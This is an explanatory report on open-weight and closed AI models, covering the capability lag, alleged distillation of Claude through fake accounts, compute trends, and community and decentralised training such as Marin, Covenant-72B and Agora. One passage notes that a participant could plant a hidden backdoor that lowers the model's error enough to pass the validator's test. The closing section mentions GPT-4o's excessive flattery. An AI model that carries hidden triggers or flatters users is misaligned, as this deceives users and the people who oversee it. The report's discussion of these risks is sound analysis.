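There is little evidence on broader ability. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it can account for at most that sixfold saving. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller distilled version, in only about 56% of comparisons, though OpenAI's mini models often do worse when a task requires recalling many facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing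 it.

### Anthropic's accusations

DeepSeek was free to distil R1 because it owned the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that the three labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

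Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it believes the labs got access through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own systems.

Some of the alleged requests would have produced training material directly. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

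The scale of the distillation Anthropic alleged grew over the year. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September it accused seven labs, including Z.AI and Xiaomi, of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

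Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, after several US agencies had issued an advisory on distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Independent researchers also objected to American claims about Kimi K3 in July, citing a lack of evidence, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by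 Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate in itself and objects mainly to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms, so the ministry's point about common practice doesn't answer its complaint. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs. The company also has a stake in the conclusion, because it supports US export controls on chips and argues that Chinese labs' progress would look much less impressive without American models to learn from.

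Even accurate counts would not show how much any model improved. At Lambert's suggested figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion. Distillation from Claude could therefore have helped MiniMax a great deal, but it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek may also have learned from other models. Researchers who compare the words that models overuse have found signs that it switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. This kind of evidence is weak, and Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

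### Why trial and error limits distillation

A model that imitates finished answers learns what good work looks like. Reinforcement learning can also teach it to recover from its own mistakes, including ones its teacher would never have made. The gains can be very large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a general capability scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

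To make gains like these, a lab needs many tasks with reliable scoring, software where the model can attempt them, and enough computing power for a very large number of attempts. Copying a rival's answers can't replace all of these, but the rival's model can help create tasks and score attempts. Anthropic says that labs use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers. Distillation can therefore make reinforcement learning cheaper, but the follower still has to do the training. Lambert expects open models to stay closest to closed ones in coding, because there is plenty of public code to learn from and programs can check much of a model's work.

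### Algorithms, computing power and secrecy

Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is less than 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1. The largest models may be exceptions. One reply in a forum discussion that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform* suggests that Claude Fable 5 may have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

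These views can be reconciled. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs discover better algorithms by running experiments, so a richer lab may gain more from running more experiments than from a bigger final training run.

The speed of algorithmic progress also affects how long a lead in computing power lasts. Suppose that better methods divide the training compute required for a given capability by g every year. A follower has G times less compute than the leader but learns the same methods at the same time. It will reach the leader's present level after

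t = ln G / ln g years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates g at about 6. If G is 10, the follower is about 15 months behind, roughly twice the lag that most testers find. If distillation also cuts the follower's costs by a factor of three, the effective gap falls to 3.3 and the lag to eight months, close to the higher estimates for early 2026.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts g much higher, at between 16 and 60, for models from 2023 to 2025. That would make the lag seven to ten months even without a separate allowance for distillation. But the estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used an unusual amount of compute for the capability they achieved. It also includes everything later developers did to catch up, possibly including distillation, so it partly measures the catch-up it is meant to explain.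 The calculation is rough, but it shows that a lag of months is not surprising if new methods spread quickly.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how much public knowledge is worth. Patel and Han trained small models using open recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The training runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They also think the main value of new designs was to make much larger runs possible. Still, most open-weight developers withhold their data recipes, so people who download their weights may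 be missing one of the most useful parts of the work.

If methods matter this much, closed labs have good reason to guard them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI was more open in November, when it published measurements of how well its models predict unseen text. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

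Publishing methods could also reduce safety. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal that would require companies to publish their algorithmic advances. The proposal's rationale was that this would be safe as long as someone monitored every group of computers large enough to exploit the advances. If 10²⁶ FLOP or less is enough to train a frontier model, more groups of computers could train one, and some might escape monitoring.

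Kaplan's statement is mostly encouraging for open developers, because they can copy any method that becomes public even though they can't copy Anthropic's data centres. The technical reports that Chinese labs publish may therefore do more than their weights to keep open developers close to the frontier.

### Why companies give weights away

Giving away an expensive model can make sense for a company that earns its money from something people use with it, as Nvidia does from chips. The same reason applies to Amazon's Ergo and Alibaba's Qwen, because both companies have large cloud businesses and customers who run free models still need servers.

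Free weights also attract developers. When Llama was the best open model, researchers in the United States and China experimented on it, and Lambert thinks their findings influenced later models. Qwen now has that role. Businesses often set up an open model once and never replace it, so being chosen early can be valuable. But only the most successful open models get many users, and Lambert expects many smaller developers to look for a niche or another way to make money.

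National policy is another motive for releasing weights. Amazon promoted Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Large 4, The Next Web reported. That gives European organisations a large model from a European supplier. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

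### How companies change their minds

A company can stop publishing weights as soon as it sees a better use for them, and Meta has changed direction more than once. In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg presented openness as the future of AI. Meta later discussed abandoning Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed model, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. By April 2026 reports suggested that Meta would also keep its next model, code-named Avocado, closed. Days later, news emerged that it planned to offer open versions "eventually". In August it released the weights of its small Muse Glimmer models, but in early December it had no model among the leading large open-weight ones.

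Since mid-2024, Alibaba has published most of its models but kept the best ones closed. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that it was moving further towards closed releases, but by December its open-weight models included Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

The lag depends only on the models whose weights companies choose to publish. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights private, the best open-weight score in early December would have been Tencent's 326 instead of 337. A company could also widen the lag by publishing weights later. Moonshot published them 12 days after it began selling access to the model. Waiting six months would have given it longer to earn money without competition from other hosts, but everyone who needed the weights would have fallen further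 behind.

### What could widen the lag

The gap in computing power could grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Both have room to expand. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, most of it outside the frontier labs.

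Chinese labs face export controls and a shortage of domestic chips, though they can rent computing power abroad or obtain smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap between the US and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Under the formula above, a rise in the compute gap from tenfold to thirtyfold would lengthen the lag by about seven months if algorithms improve sixfold a year, and by about three months if they improve sixtyfold.

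Closed labs could also reserve their best models for internal use or selected customers, which would leave others with weaker models to distill. Anthropic is working on a milder option that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. But withholding a model means earning nothing from the customers who can't use it, and competition has so far encouraged quick releases. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the AI agent period, compared with every 213 days in the early years of chatbots.

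The most uncertain influence is the use of AI for research inside the labs. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At OpenAI, the value of researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month. Progress in pretraining has accelerated there too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's code that they had not seen in training. Their error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The second figure covers less than a year, and the measurements alone don't show whether AI's help with research caused the change.

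AI can speed up engineering more than overall progress, because engineering is only part of the work and experiments still need computing power. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

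If that is right, open developers should be able to follow, since they already use reinforcement learning. If AI agents are responsible, followers will need agents of similar quality, and closed labs can decide who gets theirs. But agents could also make published work easier to copy. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on one test of reproducing research results, and fifteen months later they had reached the limit of what the test could measure.

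## Whether communities can train strong models without a large company

Companies can stop publishing weights, so open AI would depend less on their decisions if other people could train strong models too. Non-profits and public institutions have tried this in data centres that governments, donors or companies paid for. Several start-ups have tried it by using the internet to link computers that belong to many different owners.

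### Non-profit and public projects

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They had the skills but no large computers. Google lent them chips for their early models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided 96 Nvidia A100s for GPT-NeoX-20B, which they released in February 2022. The model had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3, and its scores fell between those of a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and the largest one.

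EleutherAI later became a non-profit institute and turned to models for research. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes EleutherAI's 2023 Pythia models as among the most widely used of their kind, because researchers could use the shared recipe and intermediate checkpoints to study how a model learns. Ai2's Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, serves the same purpose with five fully open models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights.

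BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, was much larger. Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers, and French research agencies gave computing time worth about €3 million on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, where BLOOM trained on 384 A100s for three and a half months in 2022. Most of the researchers worked on data, testing and other tasks that are easy to divide, while a small team of engineers managed the training run. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and trained on about 366 billion tokens, which took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. It still ranked below GPT-3, then two years old, on Stanford's HELM tests. Those tests are in English, which made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text.

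Switzerland built its national model, Apertus, with public money. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. The base model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general language tests, but R1 was far better than Apertus at mathematics and code, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the whole gap.

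Ai2 has the steadiest funding. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models, about half each. Four of the seven fully open releases that Lambert lists as important for research are Ai2's. Olmo 3, which Ettinger and colleagues released in November 2025, came close to matching Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size that Alibaba released that April. Outsiders also use the tools behind Olmo 3. The interpretability company Goodfire used Ai2's post-training software to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples.

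The table compares each project's model with the company model nearest to it in size and ability. Snowball comes from Marin, a project that began at Stanford.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Who provided the computing power | Nearest company model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 6 × 10²² | CoreWeave | Below the largest GPT-3 (2020) |
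| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 4 × 10²³ | French state | Below GPT-3 (2020) |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Swiss state | Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 10²⁴ | Ai2 | Close to Qwen3 32B (April 2025) |
| Marin Snowball | October 2026 | 67 billion (2 billion active) | 10²³ | Google | gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) |

The more recent community models are 7 to 15 months behind company models of roughly the same class, which were already well behind the frontier. Every project also needed a government, a wealthy donor or a technology company to provide or pay for its chips.

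### Marin

Of these projects, Marin works most like Linux. During training, its developers publish their code, data recipes and experiments, including failed ones, and anyone can follow or join the discussion on GitHub and Discord.

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin in 2024. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the project had one full-time worker. The team trained Marin 8B on chips lent by Google, and it matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. They started training the next model, with 32 billion weights, on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. Its error jumped repeatedly during training, and the team had to change the design and move to steadier hardware to finish. Hall concluded that Marin had more or less reached the limit of what one person could do with borrowed machines.

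The non-profit Open Athena then took on the project and now employs ten people to work on it. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a much larger run. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing power, which came from 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The team planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve, and finished pretraining on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026). At the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for older chips, 80 days would cost $2.9 million.

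Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) put the planned compute for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is two-thirds of the estimate for R1 and about 1/37 of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that Kaplan said most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Open Athena calls the Marin run the largest open and live training run in history. The model has more parameters than any in the table, but it uses only 23 billion of them for each token, so its planned compute is less than half of what Apertus took.

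Dial places Marin among projects that want to approach the frontier but whose models would still be valuable without being the best. That made the team cautious. Before the main run, they trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion weights, using about 1% of the final compute. They used these to predict the large model's error and published the prediction in advance. Two earlier Marin runs had ended within 1% of their targets. Reliable forecasts help anyone who wants to improve a training method, because a university can afford to run a small experiment to predict the results of a large one.

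Other problems appear only on large machines. In the month before launch, Dial's team ran as much as they could on the new chips and looked through the results by hand. They found a calculation error that made the weights in the model's last layer collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in roughly one run out of ten. Even a large group of contributors with access to the code would struggle to find such a fault without a cluster.

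Outside contributors have done more in post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from people outside Open Athena and Stanford. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Center trained it to correct its own mistakes, and Donghyun Lee of Berkeley worked on the reinforcement learning software. The project tracked more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and the released one descends from 14 models through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging. So contributors' separate work on a model can sometimes be combined into a better one, at least when a central team tests every version and chooses what to keep.

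Feuer estimates that Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Its average rank on the project's tests was 8.13, compared with 8.93 for gpt-oss, where lower is better. A difference of less than 4.14 could be chance, so these tests don't show that either model is better. The 535-billion-weight model should be stronger, but how it compares with company models will depend heavily on its post-training.

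After two years, a small paid staff does most of the work on Marin, though they do it in public. Linux also has a small core team, but it could draw on thousands of contributors, while Marin's acknowledgments so far list only a handful of researchers.

### Software for training and running models

Open development is much stronger in the software that companies use to train and run models. vLLM, which began at Berkeley in 2023, and SGLang are the standard open programs for serving a model to many users at once. They group requests from different users so that the chips read the weights once per group, and they manage the memory that holds each conversation. vLLM's best-known idea was to divide that memory into small blocks, as an operating system does, instead of reserving a large area for each user in case of a long conversation. This lets one chip serve more people. DeepSeek has said it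 built its own serving system from an early copy of vLLM. Researchers across the field also test models with EleutherAI's evaluation harness.

Companies now measure their own systems against open ones. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) uses vLLM and SGLang as baselines. The company's optimisation system, Maxwell, tuned DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for one type of Nvidia chip and reached three times vLLM's peak output. With more than a hundred sessions running at once, each user got answers about twice as fast. The result covers one model on one type of chip, but it shows how much a company may gain by tuning a system privately, even when a good open one is available to everyone.

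Reinforcement learning is a serious weakness for community projects. Feuer writes that the open software for it lags behind what the frontier labs use and that very little high-quality training material is public. Newer companies get around this by buying private data and hiring large engineering teams to build their own systems, and they sometimes release weaker versions. Marin started from two open programs, SkyRL and Harbor, and had to build much of the rest.

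### How to train a model over the internet

Open communities could depend less on donors if they could pool their own computers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two approaches that people often confuse. Distributed training means that one organisation trains a model across several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, while decentralised training uses computers contributed by many parties, with no central organisation coordinating them. Kryś and colleagues report that no project had fully achieved decentralised training when they wrote.

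The main obstacle is the slow connection between computers. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own batch of text, and the groups exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Sending and receiving a 32-bit number for each weight would take about 8 days, and training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

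In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that makes exchanges rare. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a descendant of it, SparseLoCo, to train a model with 72 billion weights. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
2. Each one trains alone for 30 steps on its own share of the text, which takes about 20 minutes.
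3. Each one works out how far its weights have moved, compresses that change and uploads it to online storage.
4. Everyone downloads the selected changes, averages them and applies the average, so all of them again have the same weights.

In symbols, θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round and θᵣ for the weights of participant r after training alone. The change is

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

The participant doesn't send Δᵣ itself. It sends a compressed version,

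Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

Top-k keeps only the largest numbers and drops the others, and Q rounds the ones that remain. The term eᵣ is a store of everything the participant has left out so far, and β, set at 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. After sending, the participant updates the store:

eᵣ(new) = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ

Finally, everyone applies the average of the R compressed changes:

θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ̂₁ + Δ̂₂ + … + Δ̂ᵣ₌ᴿ) / R

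Here α sets the step size. It was 1 for most of the run, and Lidin and colleagues lowered it to 0.65 when progress slowed near the end.

Such heavy compression is possible because each participant stores the changes it doesn't send. Suppose each round of training calls for a change of 0.002 to one weight, but other weights always have larger changes. The participant would never send this change on its own, but the stored amount grows to 0.0039 after two rounds and 0.0057 after three, and can eventually reach 0.04, twenty times the original. At some point it is usually large enough to send.

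SparseLoCo divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers, each of which would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number. The participant sends only the 64 largest numbers in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits can label 4,096 positions. That makes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer. This compression reduces a full set of changes for the model from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Because participants exchange changes only once every 30 steps, total traffic is about 4,400 times lower than if they sent the full set after each step.

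The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect, the figure was 82% with a model about a seventh of the size.

When participants work alone for longer, their models drift apart, and the average of those models is somewhat worse than what joint training would have produced. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight had about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 participants, they would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same model.

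### Checking the work of strangers

INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants, but anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B and earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. The rewards gave people a reason to fake work, so a system called Gauntlet decided whose changes to the model to use.

In its main test, a validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text, applies one participant's change, and measures again. A useful change lowers the error. Testing everyone every time would be slow, so the validator tests some participants in each round and keeps a running rating of each, like a player's rating in a game. It also runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether they started the round with the current weights.

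Someone could still cheat by copying another participant's upload. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns participants different pieces of text and compares how much each participant's change improves the model on the assigned text and on other text. If the change helps more on the other text, the participant probably did not do the assigned work and gets a negative score. Gauntlet also rescales each accepted change to the typical size, so nobody can dominate the average by sending an enormous one.

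On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and 16.9 of them had their changes accepted, out of a maximum of 20. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Most of the checks on these changes are designed to catch laziness and faults. A hostile participant might plant harmful behaviour that appears only in rare situations while still lowering the model's average error, and this would be hard to detect with the main test. Similarly, the attacker who put a backdoor in xz did a good deal of useful work first.

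### What Covenant-72B achieved

Covenant-72B was the largest decentralised pretraining run when Lidin and colleagues published their report in March 2026. They compared it with INTELLECT-1 and two models trained in ordinary data centres, K2 from the open research project LLM360 and Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Of the four benchmarks, MMLU tests school and professional knowledge, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and the other two test everyday reasoning.

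| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it trained | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 0.6 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 32.7% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
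| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 63.3% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B is a big advance on INTELLECT-1, whose MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Covenant-72B also matched Llama 2 70B on MMLU with little more than half the compute, though it scored lower on everyday reasoning.

But Llama 2 was almost three years old by then, and Covenant-72B was trained on better public data, which Patel and Han found to be a large source of efficiency. A data centre using the same compute in 2026 should therefore have beaten Llama 2 comfortably. The comparison shows that training over the internet works at this size, but not how much it lowers the model's quality. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same text in a data centre.

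The finished chat version is also far behind current company models. It scored 26.3% on MATH, higher than the chat versions of K2 and Llama 2. More than a year earlier, DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with about a fiftieth of the weights, scored 83.9% on problems from the same collection, though it reasons at length before answering.

Training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²)). That is less than a quarter more than BLOOM took in 2022 and about 1/210 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

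The hardware requirement also excluded most people who own a computer, although no one needed permission to join. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. If everyone had brought the minimum, an average round would have used about 135 chips.

### Training on home computers

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that the start-up Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The run used 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards.

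In Covenant-72B, each participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Agora instead cuts the model into seven stages, and each machine holds only one. A coordinating program sends a batch of text through one machine per stage, then sends the corrections back through them. Agora compresses the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Machines with the same stage each train their own copy and occasionally average a small share of their weights in the background, so no machine has to wait. BigScience's *Petals* had already used a similar idea to run finished models. People each load part of a large model and together generate up to 6 tokens a second from Llama 2 70B, which is fast enough for a chatbot.

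Machines joined Agora 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Each unit of computing power still produced 63% as much training as it would have in a cluster of H100s, and the final model was only slightly worse than one Pluralis trained centrally for comparison. In smaller experiments, training still worked well when some machines were ten times as fast as others. Results got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

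Avraham and colleagues expect the method to work better for larger models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computation inside each stage, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. The benefit shrinks if a larger model also needs more stages, because each batch must then pass between machines more times.

The run was still small, using about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, 18 times less than Covenant-72B. Pluralis also controlled more of it than the word "permissionless" suggests. The company ran the service that admitted new machines, checked their speed, memory and software, and assigned each one a stage. It also supplied some of the machines and stored copies of the model.

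### Who pays, and who gets the weights

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pluralis, argues that people will not pay for large training runs unless they can earn the money back, which they can't do if everyone has a free copy of the model. It proposes a model that many people train but nobody can download.

Because each machine holds only one stage, no participant starts with the full model. But someone could keep leaving and rejoining until they had collected every stage. Long and colleagues prevent this by regularly scrambling the connections between stages. If one stage ends by multiplying its signal by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying it by U, the system picks a random matrix T and changes them to

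V′ = VT and U′ = T⁻¹U

Since T × T⁻¹ cancels out, V′U′ equals VU, and the whole model behaves as before. However, stages copied at different times don't fit together. In tests on models with about 0.5 and 1 billion weights, 10,000 such changes made almost no difference to the output. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set by further training needed at least 60% as many tokens as training a model from scratch.

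Such a model could have public code and data, and anyone could help train it, but its weights would be inaccessible. Most companies that release models do the reverse, sharing the weights but not the code and data. Users couldn't study the model offline, change it freely or keep it if the network closed. It might spread power among the network's owners, but it would lack most of what makes open-weight models useful to everyone else.

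### How large decentralised runs could become

In December 2025, Epoch AI judged that known techniques could probably be combined to train a frontier-scale model over the internet, but it was unsure whether anyone could gather enough computers. The largest decentralised training runs at the time used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Their compute had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

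Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long and looked at older networks to gauge the limit. At its peak in 2020, Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, had enough power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money, has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would buy an AI data centre capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. The gap between the two examples also suggests that payment matters more than goodwill, which supports Pluralis's diagnosis but not necessarily its remedy.

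Funding has been modest so far. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the six best-known start-ups in the field had together raised about $145 million, slightly less than Ai2 received for its open models. Anthropic now spends more than that on computing in two days.

Large companies can also use any method that works. Google DeepMind reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) that it trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times as fast as older methods would have allowed over the same connections. In another test, models trained this way scored 64.1% on average, against 64.4% for ordinary training. Google can also use the technique to train on spare and older chips.

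Decentralised projects may have a better chance in reinforcement learning. Most of the work consists of a model attempting problems, which separate machines can do with slightly outdated weights and little communication. Prime Intellect gathered attempts from more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did slightly worse than QwQ-32B, though the decentralised network may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a data centre.

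More efficient pretraining would help communities more than any likely growth in their networks. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting unseen text with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run used about half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost about $0.5 million. Six months earlier, strangers pooling their computing power over the internet had used roughly three times as much compute as Magic's run to train Covenant-72B. If methods like Magic's become public, that pooled power would be enough to pretrain a model of the same quality as Magic's, though the model would still need the reinforcement learning that open projects find hard.

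## What open models make possible in safety research

Most safety researchers need to find out why an existing large model deceives, flatters or gives dangerous advice, and how to stop it. They don't need to train one themselves, but how much they can learn depends on how much of the model they can access.

### What each level of access allows

Outsiders who study a closed model can usually only send it questions and read the answers. This lets them measure how often the model misbehaves, and it is how they discovered GPT-4o's excessive flattery in 2025, but it rarely reveals the cause. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples, so researchers can see how training changes its answers but not what changes inside it.

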